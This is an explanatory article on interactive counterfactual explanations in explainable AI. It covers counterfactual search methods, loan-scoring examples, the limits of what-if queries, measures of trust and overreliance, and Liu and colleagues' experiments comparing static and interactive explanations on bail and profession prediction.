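# Interactive counterfactual explanations and their effects on human trust and performance

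## What an interactive counterfactual explanation is

An interactive counterfactual explanation lets a person change the information that goes into a predictive model and see how the prediction changes. It is part of explainable AI, a field that tries to make the output of such models understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. Courts use predictive models to judge whether a defendant is likely to reoffend, and universities use them to sort applications. Most explanations of their predictions are static, which means the user can only read a fixed display, such as a list of the factors that counted most. Interactive explanations were introduced as an alternative, based on the idea that people understand something better when they can ask about it. Experiments since 2019 have only partly supported this idea. People often rate interactive explanations as more useful than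 static ones without making more accurate decisions.

### One refusal, four displays

The usual example is a loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes a bank refusing a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and would have got it on £45,000. To extend the example, suppose the bank uses a prediction model with four inputs, also called features: the applicant's income, her existing debt, her late payments over the past two years and her years in her current job. A prediction model is a rule, learned from past cases called training data, that turns inputs into a prediction, here whether she will repay. If *x* is her inputs and *f* is the model, then *f(x)* is the prediction. The bank refuses her because *f(x)* falls below its cut-off.

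Feature highlighting shows her income and late payments in red because they pushed the prediction towards refusal, and her years in the job in green because they pushed it towards approval. It doesn't show how much more income she would have needed to be approved.

A confidence score of, say, 80 per cent for refusal suggests to her that the case was not a close one, but gives her no reason for the refusal.

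An algorithm generates a counterfactual by looking for a small change to the inputs that would alter the prediction. For example, a rejected loan applicant might read that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. This gives her a target, but it may be useless if she can't raise her income by half, and she still doesn't know whether paying off debt would have worked as well.

In a what-if query, the user changes the inputs herself and sees the model's new prediction. For example, an applicant who was refused might keep her income the same and set her late payments to zero, but the model still predicts refusal. When she also halves her debt, the prediction changes to approval. She has found a way to get approval that the generated counterfactual didn't include, but she had to think of it herself and might have given up after the first try.

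An explanation can be counterfactual without being interactive, though people tend to conflate the two. "Counterfactual" describes the content, which is a changed version of an input and the prediction the model would give for it. "Interactive" means that the content changes in response to what the user does. Highlighting and confidence scores are static explanations, and so is a generated counterfactual that a bank prints in a letter if the recipient can do nothing further with it.

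### The closest changed input

Wachter and colleagues wanted companies to be able to explain an automated decision without disclosing how the model works inside. Their explanations have a set form: the score came out as it did because certain variables had certain values, and with other values for those variables, and everything else constant, a different score would have come out. A great many changed inputs fit that description. A millionaire with no debts would have got the loan too. So they ask for the change that alters as little as possible, the "closest possible world" in which the prediction is different:

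$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

Here *x′* is the changed input, *y′* is the prediction the applicant wants, and *d* measures how far the changed input lies from the original. To compute an answer, Wachter and colleagues rewrite the condition as a penalty:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \, (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term grows as the prediction moves further from the one she wants, and λ sets the weight of that term. The algorithm solves for *x′*, then raises λ and solves again until the prediction is close enough to *y′*. Different starting points can lead to different answers, so the researchers run the algorithm several times from random starts and keep the best result. They note that the other results can serve as alternative explanations.

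Everything now hangs on *d*. They suggest adding up the changes to each feature *k*, after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is how far a typical case lies from the median:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Suppose a typical applicant's income is £10,000 away from the median income, and a typical number of late payments is one away from the median number. A £15,000 rise in income then counts as a change of 1.5, and removing two late payments counts as a change of 2. If either change would flip the prediction, the algorithm reports the income change because it is smaller. Using this measure also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short enough to read.

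Wachter and colleagues' own trial shows how much the choice of distance measure matters. They used a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and a prediction above the mean. The algorithm looked for the smallest change that would have lowered the prediction to the mean. With an ordinary squared distance, it proposed a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. With the weighted distance, it left the grade average alone and proposed an exam score of 32.4. The "smallest change" therefore depends partly on the model and partly on the distance measure someone chose. Wachter and colleagues also concede that the smallest change is not always the one a person most needs to hear about, and they would often rather give several.

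### Editing the input, or steering the search

This field has no agreed definition of interactivity. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (Bertrand et al., 2023) reviewed 48 studies with users and sorted the interactive techniques into selective, mutable and dialogic groups. For counterfactuals, the most important distinction is whether users make the change themselves or tell an algorithm what kind of change to look for.

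In the simpler arrangement, users edit the input directly. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, built an interface to a linear model (one that adds up weighted features) for graduate school admissions. Users could change an applicant's attributes and see the decision change among four labels, from strong reject to strong accept. Users of the static version could only scroll through a fixed set of profiles. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, also worked with linear models. They gave people sliders and menus for changing a defendant's record and, in a task based on short biographies, let them delete words from the text.

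Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, studied steering. Some of their participants could weight features or exclude them, and the algorithm then generated new counterfactuals. In the formula, a weight can be thought of as a change to *d*, and an exclusion as a constraint that keeps part of *x* fixed. The refused applicant could exclude her income and ask for a change she might be able to make.

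A loan applicant can use an edit to see what would happen if she did a particular thing. Often the prediction wouldn't change, which is worth knowing. She can use steering to see what it would take to get the loan. Neither is much use to someone with no idea what to try. Kölmel and colleagues worry that people new to such tools may have no hypothesis to test with the controls.

Interactive explanations are difficult to compare with static ones because a person who can enter any profile can see predictions that a person with a fixed set of profiles never sees. If the first person understands the model better, the cause might be the control over the profiles or the extra information. An experiment has information parity when every group can obtain the same information and only the form of interaction differs.

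### Where the idea of conversation comes from

The argument that sliders help people understand starts from how people explain things to one another. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on the subject, mostly by philosophers and psychologists, and criticized AI researchers for relying on their own intuitions instead. Two of the findings bear on counterfactuals. First, people's why-questions are contrastive, so someone who asks why P happened wants to know why P happened rather than some Q. Second, explanation is social. The explainer passes on knowledge in a conversation and adapts the explanation to what they think the other person already believes.

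Miller draws on the psychologist Denis Hilton for the social part of explanation. Hilton distinguished finding the cause of an event from explaining it to someone. An explanation succeeds when it fills a gap in the listener's knowledge, so the explainer has to keep to what is relevant to the question and leave out what the listener already knows. Miller gives the example of an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods. A user asks why it labeled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", and the program answers that the animal has eight legs. The user then asks where the link between spiders and eight legs came from, and after that why the answer was not an octopus. Each question follows from the previous answer, whereas the designer of a static display has to guess in advance which question the user will have.

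Liu and colleagues turned this idea into a hypothesis about decision aids. They describe highlighting and confidence scores as a one-way conversation from the AI to the human, which may not be enough for the human to understand a prediction. What-if queries make the conversation two-way. Liu and colleagues expected this to improve both people's decisions and their opinion of the assistance, but they found better opinions in only two of three tasks and better decisions in none.

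Besides Miller, they cite the psychologist Tania Lombrozo for the view that an explanation is a by-product of interaction between the person who explains and the person who listens. Lombrozo's 2006 review, *The structure and function of explanations*, supports this view less closely than the citation suggests. It calls explanations "the currency in which we exchange beliefs", but it concerns reasoning inside one person's head and refers readers to Hilton for communication. The conversational idea is far more Hilton's than Lombrozo's. Miller credits Lombrozo with a different point, that explanation is both a process and a product, and then argues for a further, social process.

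A what-if query is a limited form of conversation. It can still count as one when the user moves a slider instead of speaking, because Miller says outright that the exchange need not be in natural language. But in Hilton's account, the explainer works out what puzzles the listener and picks the cause that would resolve it. A slider user has to find the right question alone and then work out what a changed prediction means. Mindlin, Robrecht and Cimiano describe the state of the art as "one-shot, non-personalized, and one-way", and put more hope in systems that hold a dialogue than in dashboards. Research on human explanation therefore gives a good reason to try interactive explanations, but a much weaker reason to expect an interface made of sliders to work.

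### The model does not learn from the edits

An interactive counterfactual explanation does not change the model as the user interacts with it. In interactive machine learning, by contrast, users, typically data scientists or other experts, correct a model during training, the model trains on the corrections, and the cycle repeats, usually to improve the model. Kölmel and colleagues trace this line of work to a 2003 paper by Fails and Olsen. Liu and colleagues distinguish their own work from it, since they want to improve the person's decisions and their AI stays the same throughout.

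A model's weights, *w*, are the numbers it acquires in training. Training holds the past cases fixed and searches for the *w* that fits them best. The search for a generated counterfactual holds *w* fixed and looks for an *x′*. A what-if query also holds *w* fixed but involves no search, since the user supplies *x′* and the computer calculates *f(x′)*. The method therefore applies to any model that accepts a changed input, whether a linear model or a large neural network.

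Even if the applicant tries fifty variations, the next person with her original inputs gets the same refusal, because her queries don't change the model. If she finds something absurd, such as a prediction that worsens as her debts fall, she has to report it to someone at the bank to get it fixed.

### What the experiments measure

So far the user has been the applicant. In experiments on decisions, the user is the decision-maker, who judges a case with the model's prediction as advice. Wachter and colleagues defended counterfactuals as a way to help applicants understand a refusal, contest it or do better next time. A loan officer mainly wants to know whether the prediction is right, and a counterfactual can correctly state what would have changed the prediction without showing whether it is right.

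Suppose an officer judges 100 applications with the help of a model that gets 70 of them right. Her decision accuracy is the share she gets right, and her accuracy gain is that share minus the model's accuracy on the same cases. Overreliance, which Liu and colleagues call overtrust, is following the model when it is wrong. If she copies the model every time, her accuracy is 70 per cent, her gain is zero, and she has followed all 30 of its errors.

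If she instead overrules it 20 times, ten times rightly and ten times wrongly, her accuracy is still 70 per cent and her gain still zero, but she has followed only 20 of the errors. If just five of the 20 overrulings are right, she has corrected five errors and overruled 15 correct predictions. Her accuracy falls to 60 per cent, even though she relies on the model's errors less than the officer who copied everything. Reducing overreliance improves accuracy only if the person can tell which predictions to reject.

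Researchers hope for complementary performance, in which a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. Accuracy gain compares their joint accuracy with the model's, but not with the person's. It is also fairer than plain accuracy when an experiment includes out-of-distribution cases, which are of a kind missing from the training data. The models in Liu and colleagues' study did worse on such cases, so the people they assisted could also do worse, for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

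Other measures cover how well users understand the model and their attitude toward it. Simulation accuracy is how often a person correctly predicts the model's output on a new input. Cheng and colleagues tested this kind of understanding with a twelve-question quiz. In one question, participants had to say whether a higher verbal score or a higher quantitative score would help an applicant more. The researchers also hid the names of some attributes, because anyone can guess that a higher grade average helps without understanding the algorithm. They separately asked participants how well they thought they understood the algorithm.

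Researchers measure perceived usefulness by asking people whether the assistance helped, as Liu and colleagues did in an exit survey. They also measure reported trust with a questionnaire; Cheng and colleagues used a seven-point scale. People demonstrate trust when they choose to rely on the model. Liu and colleagues read agreement with a visible prediction as trust, which is convenient but risky, because an officer who agrees with the model but would have refused the applicant anyway also counts as trusting it. Choosing to hand the case over to the model is better evidence of trust.

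The table gives one way in which each measure can part company with the others.

| Measure | What researchers record | How it can come apart from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | Share of cases the assisted person gets right | It can rise because the model is good, with no help from the explanation |
| Accuracy gain | That share minus the model's accuracy on the same cases | It is zero for someone who copies the model, however much she likes or understands it |
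| Overreliance | How often the person follows a wrong prediction | It falls if she rejects advice at random, and her accuracy may fall with it |
| Simulation accuracy | Correct predictions of the model's output | She can foresee a wrong output exactly without knowing that it is wrong |
| Perceived usefulness | Her answer to a survey question | A hard task may feel easier while her answers stay the same |
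| Reported trust | Her score on a questionnaire | She may understand the model well and still object to a machine deciding |
| Demonstrated trust | Her choice to rely on the model | She may distrust the model and rely on it anyway, because she trusts her own judgement less |

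## What changing an input can and cannot tell a user

A what-if query is a small experiment on a model. How much the user learns from it depends on the kind of model, the changes she tries, and whether she wants to know about the model or about the case in front of her.

### A loan score, worked through

Suppose a bank scores applicants on their income, in thousands of pounds, and their number of missed payments:

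$$s = 0.04 \times \text{income} - 0.8 \times \text{missed payments} - 1.0$$

The bank approves anyone who scores 0 or above. An applicant with an income of £40,000 and one missed payment scores 1.6 − 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so the bank refuses her.

Feature highlighting shows her only that income raises the score and missed payments lower it. Liu and colleagues built their static display this way, colouring the features but omitting the coefficients, the numbers that multiply them. Shading features by the size of their coefficients can also mislead, because that size depends on the units. Here 0.8 is twenty times the income coefficient of 0.04, but the same model would have an income coefficient of 0.4 if the bank counted income in tens of thousands.

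She can see from a confidence score how close she came to approval. If the bank converts scores to probabilities with the standard logistic function, a score of −0.2 corresponds to a 55 per cent probability of refusal, so the decision was close.

She can learn from two edits what would have changed the decision. With an income of £45,000 she scores 0, and with no missed payments she scores 0.6, so either change alone would have brought approval. Even if the screen shows only the decision, she can find the income cut-off by trial, since £44,000 fails and £45,000 passes. If she sets missed payments to zero and tries again, the cut-off drops to £25,000. One missed payment therefore lowers her score as much as a £20,000 drop in income.

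She could have worked all of this out from the printed formula. A static explanation of a linear model can contain everything that unlimited queries would reveal, so editing inputs mostly saves the user some arithmetic.

With more complicated models, highlighting can get even the direction of a feature's effect wrong. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two common ways of calculating how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Both methods make the contributions add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction over some reference cases. If a model's only input is income, income gets the whole difference, so its contribution is positive whenever the prediction is above average. But suppose the model's score peaks at an income of £35,000 and then falls. An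 applicant on £40,000 could still score above average, so income would count as positive even though a pay rise would lower their score.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem is general. For models as flexible as an ordinary neural network, a user who relies on these contributions to guess whether raising a feature will raise the prediction is not guaranteed to do better than chance. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, and both methods came close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. For linear models, all the methods they tested are exact.

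Their alternative is to query the model many times. Suppose the user wants to know whether changing one feature by up to δ can move the output by more than ε, and the output never changes more than *L* times as fast as the input. If she tries *n* random values in that range, her chance of detecting a real effect is at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five queries give her a 92 per cent chance. For ten features that may act together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 queries. A computer can run that many, but no user will make them by hand with a slider.

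### When single edits miss the answer

Now suppose the bank's model refuses anyone who has a missed payment or high debt, and this applicant has both.

| Missed payment | High debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Refuse (her own case) |
| No | Yes | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Refuse |
| No | No | Approve |

Suppose a user removes the missed payment from a rejected loan application, and the model still rejects it. She puts the missed payment back, lowers the debt, and gets another rejection. The decision depends only on these two features, but she could easily conclude that neither matters. Static explanations can show that both do. SHAP would attribute the rejection equally to the two features if its reference case were a debt-free applicant who had never missed a payment. An algorithm that generates counterfactuals can change both features at once and find the only combination that gets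 approval.

The linear score can cause the same confusion if the screen shows only the decision. An applicant with an income of £20,000 and one missed payment scores −1.0. Removing the missed payment alone raises her score to −0.2, as does doubling her income alone, so she sees a refusal each time. Making both changes would raise it to 0.6. Showing her the score would solve this problem because she could see each change bring her closer to approval, but the either-or rule has no partial progress to show.

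In sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output depends on its inputs, this is a familiar weakness of changing one factor at a time. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) acknowledges a good reason for the method's popularity: if only one input moved, the change in the output must come from that input. But the method covers little of the range of possible inputs, as *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) proves geometrically. If all possible inputs form a cube with the original case at the centre, single changes reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so they all stay within the largest ball that fits inside the cube. That ball fills about half the cube when there are three inputs, but only a quarter of one per cent when there are ten. Many modellers still work this way, and according to *Sensitivity analysis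 in real options studies* (2026), most people outside the speciality take sensitivity analysis to mean changing one variable at a time.

A user who changes inputs through menus can also test only a small fraction of the possible profiles in a short session. Seven features with five possible values each make 5⁷ = 78,125 profiles, of which only 7 × 4 = 28 differ from the original in exactly one feature. At ten seconds a query, a user could try those 28 in under five minutes. Trying the 336 profiles that differ in two features would take nearly another hour, and the full set would take about nine days without a break.

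The unexplored profiles matter when inputs interact, meaning that changing two together has a different effect from the sum of the separate changes. The either-or rule is an extreme case. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives a milder one, in which the output is the probability that a patient has a disease. Raising the probability of a positive result on either of two tests alone barely changed the disease probability, but raising both increased it steeply. A linear score has no interactions, so a user who can see the score can work out the whole model by changing each feature once. The linear models in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues therefore gave participants an easier task than many real models would.

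### Impossible profiles and favourite questions

Sliders let a user change each input independently, even though the facts about a real person constrain one another. A user can ask about a 20-year-old with fifteen years in her current job, or a defendant with five convictions and no arrests, and a linear model will produce a score for either. *Sensitivity analysis of a galaxy formation model* (2019) warns that techniques of this kind cannot detect physically impossible combinations of inputs. This limitation did not affect that study, because its parameters could all vary freely, but it does matter for personal records. A prediction for an impossible person shows how the formula extends beyond its training data, and a user may take a strange result as evidence that the model is wrong about real people.

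Designers could block unlikely combinations of inputs, but someone would have to decide which ones. An auditor checking for discrimination, for example, may want to change a defendant's race alone, even if two real defendants are unlikely to differ only in race.

Users also choose what to test, and they tend to start from what they suspect. A loan officer who believes that people in new jobs are bad risks might shorten an applicant's time in the job and see the score drop. This would seem to confirm her belief, even if the drop is tiny and debt counts for ten times as much. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a similar problem with displays of feature importance. A display that matches people's intuitions can feed confirmation bias, and when there is a mismatch, people often find it easier to explain it away. Editing inputs could make this worse, because users select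 the evidence as well as interpret it.

Highlighting may help by suggesting what to try. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked people to edit hotel reviews to make a classifier less confident in its prediction that a review was genuine or fake. If the words "My" and "family" were highlighted, a participant might guess that the classifier associated relatives with fake reviews, reword the sentence and see the new confidence within seconds. More than 40 per cent of edits changed highlighted text. This suggests that people used the highlights to decide what to edit, though some of those words may have been obvious ones to change anyway.

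### Knowing the model and knowing the answer

Editing an input gives a user sound causal knowledge, but only about the model. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) discusses a set of hotel reviews in which the fake ones were written by paid crowdworkers about hotels in Chicago. People who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood, and the word "Chicago" became a sign of deception. Deleting that word from a fake review would make the model rate it as more likely to be genuine, but the review would still be fake. Similarly, a loan applicant might raise her score by reporting income she doesn't have, without becoming more likely to repay. If her partner finds a job, she may become more likely to repay even though her score stays the same.

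A loan officer needs to know when the model is wrong, but Chen and colleagues argue that she cannot learn this from an explanation alone. They distinguish between the true answer, the model's prediction and the model's error, which occurs when the two differ. An explanation derived from the model can help a person guess a hidden prediction. Once the prediction is visible, the explanation can help her find the true answer or spot an error only if she has some knowledge of the task. Their proof assumes that the prediction is already the best the model can do, so no better one can be derived from the model.

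They illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. Highlighting "basketball" teaches the alien that the model associates this string of symbols with sport, but not what sport is or when the model has misfiled a text. A person can do better because she knows, for example, that race should play no part in predicting reoffending. If she lowers an applicant's debts and sees the score fall, she has grounds to distrust the model, but only because she understands debt.

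Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to reach a similar result. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who has all the inputs and knows exactly how they relate to outcomes. An explanation computed from the inputs and the prediction gives her no new information. The answer to a what-if query wouldn't help her either, because it concerns a hypothetical applicant.

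Real people overlook things, so an explanation can still help them use information they already had. Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people were poor at spotting fake reviews unaided, and highlighting raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by about 7, so the content of the explanation may account for only part of the benefit. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, which they could already do well, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

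Under Fok and Weld's stricter condition, an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person check the answer. For example, if an AI's answer is that a maze has a way out, a drawing of the path lets anyone check it. They sorted 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that people could check the answer, person and AI together beat either alone. In the rest, there was either no such gain or no sign that the explanation had produced it. This is suggestive, but they already knew the results when they made those judgements. Guo and colleagues reject the condition as too narrow, because a warning that a model is unreliable does not let a person check the answer but can still lead her to rely on her own information.

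A what-if query about a loan can't show whether the applicant will repay, so it fails Fok and Weld's test. According to Guo and colleagues' account, it could still help a loan officer by drawing her attention to something she had missed. In either case, the query helps only if it changes which predictions she rejects.

### What a disagreement is worth

For yes-or-no decisions, a short formula shows how much this matters. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *d* the share of cases where the person disagrees with the model, and *q* the share of those disagreements in which the person is right. When the person and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right because there are only two possible answers.

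Liu and colleagues point out that the team is right when the person agrees with a correct prediction or disagrees with a wrong one. She disagrees with a wrong prediction in *dq* of all cases. She disagrees with a correct one in *d*(1 − *q*), which leaves *a* − *d*(1 − *q*) in which she agrees with a correct prediction. Adding the two ways of being right gives

$$\text{team accuracy} = a - d(1-q) + dq = a + d(2q - 1)$$

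The last term is the accuracy gain. It is positive only if she is right in more than half of her disagreements.

One of Liu and colleagues' bail models was 68.4 per cent accurate (*a*) on familiar kinds of case. If a person overruled it in 25 per cent of cases (*d*) and was right in 40 per cent of those (*q*), team accuracy would be 68.4 + 25 × (0.8 − 1) = 63.4 per cent. In 1,000 cases, the model would get 684 right. The person would overrule it 250 times, correcting 100 errors and spoiling 150 correct predictions, which would leave 634 right.

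This person is better than chance at finding the model's errors, but she still makes the result worse. The model is wrong 31.6 per cent of the time, so if she had picked her 250 disagreements at random, only that share would have caught an error, and team accuracy would have been 59.2 per cent. Adding to the model's accuracy gets harder as models improve. With a model that is 90 per cent accurate, random disagreements are right one time in ten, but more than half of hers would still have to be right for the team to do better than the model alone.

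The formula also shows how an explanation could raise accuracy without teaching the user anything. If it only leads this person to disagree with the model in 10 per cent of cases instead of 25, with *q* unchanged, team accuracy rises to 66.4 per cent. Deference alone cannot raise it above the model's own 68.4 per cent. The team can exceed that only if the explanation raises *q* above one half.

Liu and colleagues found hints that interactive explanations may make people's decisions worse. In one bail task, people who had interactive explanations while making decisions disagreed with the model less often than people who had used them only in training. Their disagreements were also more often wrong, although that difference was not statistically significant.

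With more than two possible answers, both can be wrong at once. The gain is then *d*(*q* − *r*), where *r* is the share of disagreements in which the model is right.

### Learning by testing, and the work of testing

The case for letting people edit inputs anyway rests largely on constructivism, the theory that people build knowledge by doing things, especially by forming and testing hypotheses. Kölmel and colleagues draw on this theory and cite research in which interactive multimedia lessons led to deeper learning than static ones, as well as a 2023 study in which data scientists came to understand AI models by repeatedly finding new cases and revising their hypotheses. In the loan example, an applicant who predicts that £42,000 will be enough, and finds that it isn't, learns something specific about her own mistake. Simply showing her the cut-off might not have corrected it.

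This argument is plausible, but the evidence comes from designed lessons and from professionals who test hypotheses at work. A first-time user may have no hypothesis to test and also has to learn the controls. Kölmel and colleagues argue that learning the controls takes attention away from the model. They distinguish knowing how to use a system from knowing how and why it works, and a person can become quick with the sliders while gaining only the first kind of knowledge. In their experiment, people who set the controls themselves reported the most mental demand and frustration.

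The two arguments conflict when features interact. To discover the either-or rule, a user has to compare four results: the original, each change alone, and both changes together. Seven features make 21 possible pairs. The queries a user would learn most from therefore also require the most planning and memory.

Kölmel and colleagues suggest giving people less freedom and more guidance, for instance by stating what an edit would test, starting from sensible default settings and suggesting examples to try. This should help newcomers most. An experienced loan officer needs fewer prompts because she already has plenty of hypotheses, but she also has more beliefs that she may seek to confirm.

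### What-if queries on a language model

Everything so far assumes that the same input always gives the same output. This is true of the loan score, and in normal use it was true of the classifiers in the experiment by Arora and colleagues, including one that used BERT, an early language model. But language models that write answers usually draw each successive piece of text from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to approval on one run and refusal on the next.

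When a model's answer to the same input varies between runs, a what-if query has to compare two rates instead of two answers. Suppose a language model approves an application in 40 per cent of runs, and in 60 per cent after the user raises the income in the prompt. If she runs each version once, there is a 48 per cent chance that she will see the same decision both times. There is a 16 per cent chance that she will see approval turn into refusal and conclude that the higher income hurt the application. Even if an edit has no effect, a single pair of runs will show a change half the time when the approval rate is 50 per cent.

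Repeated sampling solves this, but it takes many runs. With 20 runs of each version, the margin of error on the 20-point difference is about 30 points, which is too wide to show that there is any effect. With 100 runs of each, it shrinks to about 14 points. Testing 28 single edits that thoroughly, along with the original, would take 2,900 runs. Alternatively, the user can make the model always choose its most probable next piece of text. That removes most of the variation, but it no longer shows how often the model would approve her in ordinary use.

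Free text also has no fixed list of features. Changing "£40,000" to "£45,000" alters only the amount, but deleting a sentence about a missed payment also alters the length and tone of the application. To separate the effect of the fact from that of the wording, the user can rephrase the sentence without changing its meaning and compare the results. Arora and colleagues' participants could make this kind of edit by changing "My husband and I" to "We", which left the experience described in the review unchanged.

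To make a what-if query to a language model, a user has to run the edited prompt. Asking the model whether it would have approved the application with a higher income doesn't count, because the reply is new text about a hypothetical case and may not match what the model does when it receives the edited application. Kölmel and colleagues mention an interface from 2024 that let people explore a language model's behaviour through counterfactuals, and both experts and non-experts rated it useful and enjoyable.

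## Static and interactive explanations compared in bail and profession predictions

Liu and colleagues ran what is probably the largest direct comparison of static and interactive explanations as decision aids, testing whether what-if queries help people work out which predictions to reject. They used linear models, which were simple even for 2021. On each of three tasks, 1,296 people made 20 predictions, some with static explanations, some with interactive ones and some with no help.

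### Three prediction tasks

Two of the tasks concern defendants. The first uses ICPSR, a dataset the US Department of Justice collected on people arrested between 1990 and 2009. The task is to predict whether a defendant released before trial will break the terms of release by getting arrested again or failing to appear in court. Liu and colleagues left out defendants who stayed in jail, because nobody knows what they would have done if released. That left 40,551 people, each described by seven features: gender, age, race, prior arrests, prior convictions, any earlier failure to appear, and type of offence.

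The second dataset, COMPAS, became well known through an article on machine bias by the news organisation ProPublica. It covers 7,214 defendants and has seven features, including age, race, sex and number of prior crimes. The task is to predict whether each defendant will reoffend within two years.

The third dataset, BIOS, consists of 205,360 short biographies from the web. The task is to say whether the person described is a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. The original data had 29 professions, and Liu and colleagues kept five that a classifier tended to confuse. They chose this task partly because ordinary people know something about professions and might catch mistakes they would miss in a criminal record.

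The researchers trained a linear support vector machine for each dataset. In BIOS, each word was a feature. They chose simple models because linear models are easier to explain than deep ones, earlier work had found that people did better with explanations from simple models, and even a linear model was more accurate than people on these tasks.

### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

Most experiments on assisted decisions use test cases that resemble the model's training data. Liu and colleagues suspected that this favors the model, and that people would contribute more on cases that differ from that data. They therefore trained the ICPSR model only on defendants aged 25 or over, the COMPAS model only on those 26 or over, and the BIOS model only on biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies served as out-of-distribution cases.

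The table shows how accurate the models were alone and how accurate people were without seeing predictions or explanations. Random guessing would get 50 per cent of the bail cases right.

| Task | Cases | People alone | Model alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | Familiar | 60.9% | 68.4% | −7.5 |
| ICPSR | Out-of-distribution | 55.9% | 55.0% | +0.9 |
| COMPAS | Familiar | 60.0% | 65.5% | −5.5 |
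| COMPAS | Out-of-distribution | 54.5% | 56.1% | −1.6 |
| BIOS | Familiar | 63.5% | 84.1% | −20.6 |
| BIOS | Out-of-distribution | 68.4% | 76.6% | −8.2 |

The ICPSR rows exaggerate how much less accurate the model was on younger defendants than on older ones. Over the whole test set, the gap was only 2.6 percentage points. For the experiment, Liu and colleagues randomly drew five smaller pools, each with 180 familiar and 180 out-of-distribution cases, and kept the one with the largest accuracy gap. The gap was about 10 points in the ICPSR pool and 13.4 points in the cases that the unassisted group happened to see.

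The researchers wanted a clear gap between the model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar cases so that they could see whether people would behave differently on the two. But choosing a sample for this gap tends to fill the familiar half with cases the model happened to get right, and the unfamiliar half with cases it happened to get wrong. People then look worse relative to the model on familiar cases, and better on unfamiliar ones, than they would on a typical sample. The choice doesn't favour either kind of explanation, since every group got cases from the same pool.

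Younger defendants may also be harder to predict. People were at least five points less accurate on them too, even though people, unlike the model, had not been trained on older defendants. If younger defendants are harder to predict, a model trained on them would also have struggled, and the drop in accuracy is weaker evidence for an effect of unfamiliarity than it seems.

### Who saw what

Everyone began with training cases. The unassisted group saw two, while the others saw six defendants or five biographies, which an algorithm had picked to cover the features that mattered most to the model. They guessed the answer to each case, learned the correct one, and then had to identify one feature that counted towards the prediction and one that counted against it before going on.

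The static version gave the model's prediction and coloured the features to show which way each one pushed the prediction. In a biography, it coloured only the ten most important words. The interactive version added an editable copy of the defendant's profile. People could change age, prior arrests and prior convictions with sliders, and features such as race and offence type with buttons and menus, to see whether the prediction changed. In a biography, they could click on a word to delete it and click again to restore it. The interactive version also had a table of the model's weights and, for biographies, a slider that set how many words to highlight.

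Liu and colleagues varied the help people got during training separately from the live help, which was shown on screen during the 20 test cases. One group had no help at either stage. Two groups had static training, followed by static live help or none. Three had interactive training, followed by interactive live help, static live help or none. People without live help did not see the model's predictions during the test. For each task, each group had 216 people, recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each person judged ten familiar cases and ten out-of-distribution ones, picked at random from the pool.

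Liu and colleagues report that people with any interactive help took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for everyone else, but the second figure includes the unassisted group, who had very little to read. Liu's doctoral thesis on the same experiments, *Empowering Humans with Machines* (2024), gives the median time for each group. On ICPSR, people with static explanations throughout took just under 8 minutes, and those with interactive explanations throughout took just over 14.

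### Accuracy barely moved

Liu also gives each group's accuracy. Each cell below shows the percentage of cases that people got right, first for familiar cases and then for out-of-distribution cases.

| Training | Live help | ICPSR | COMPAS | BIOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60.9 / 55.9 | 60.0 / 54.5 | 63.5 / 68.4 |
| Static | None | 60.9 / 53.9 | 58.0 / 56.4 | 63.6 / 67.1 |
| Static | Static | 61.5 / 56.2 | 58.6 / 56.1 | 73.4 / 73.5 |
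| Interactive | None | 60.5 / 60.1 | 58.4 / 59.7 | 65.3 / 67.0 |
| Interactive | Static | 62.0 / 56.2 | 56.9 / 57.0 | 72.8 / 71.1 |
| Interactive | Interactive | 60.7 / 55.6 | 59.4 / 56.3 | 72.4 / 72.8 |

The cleanest comparison is between people who had static explanations throughout and those who had interactive ones throughout. In six comparisons, the two groups' accuracy differed by at most one percentage point. The interactive group was less accurate in four of them, but none of the six differences was statistically significant.

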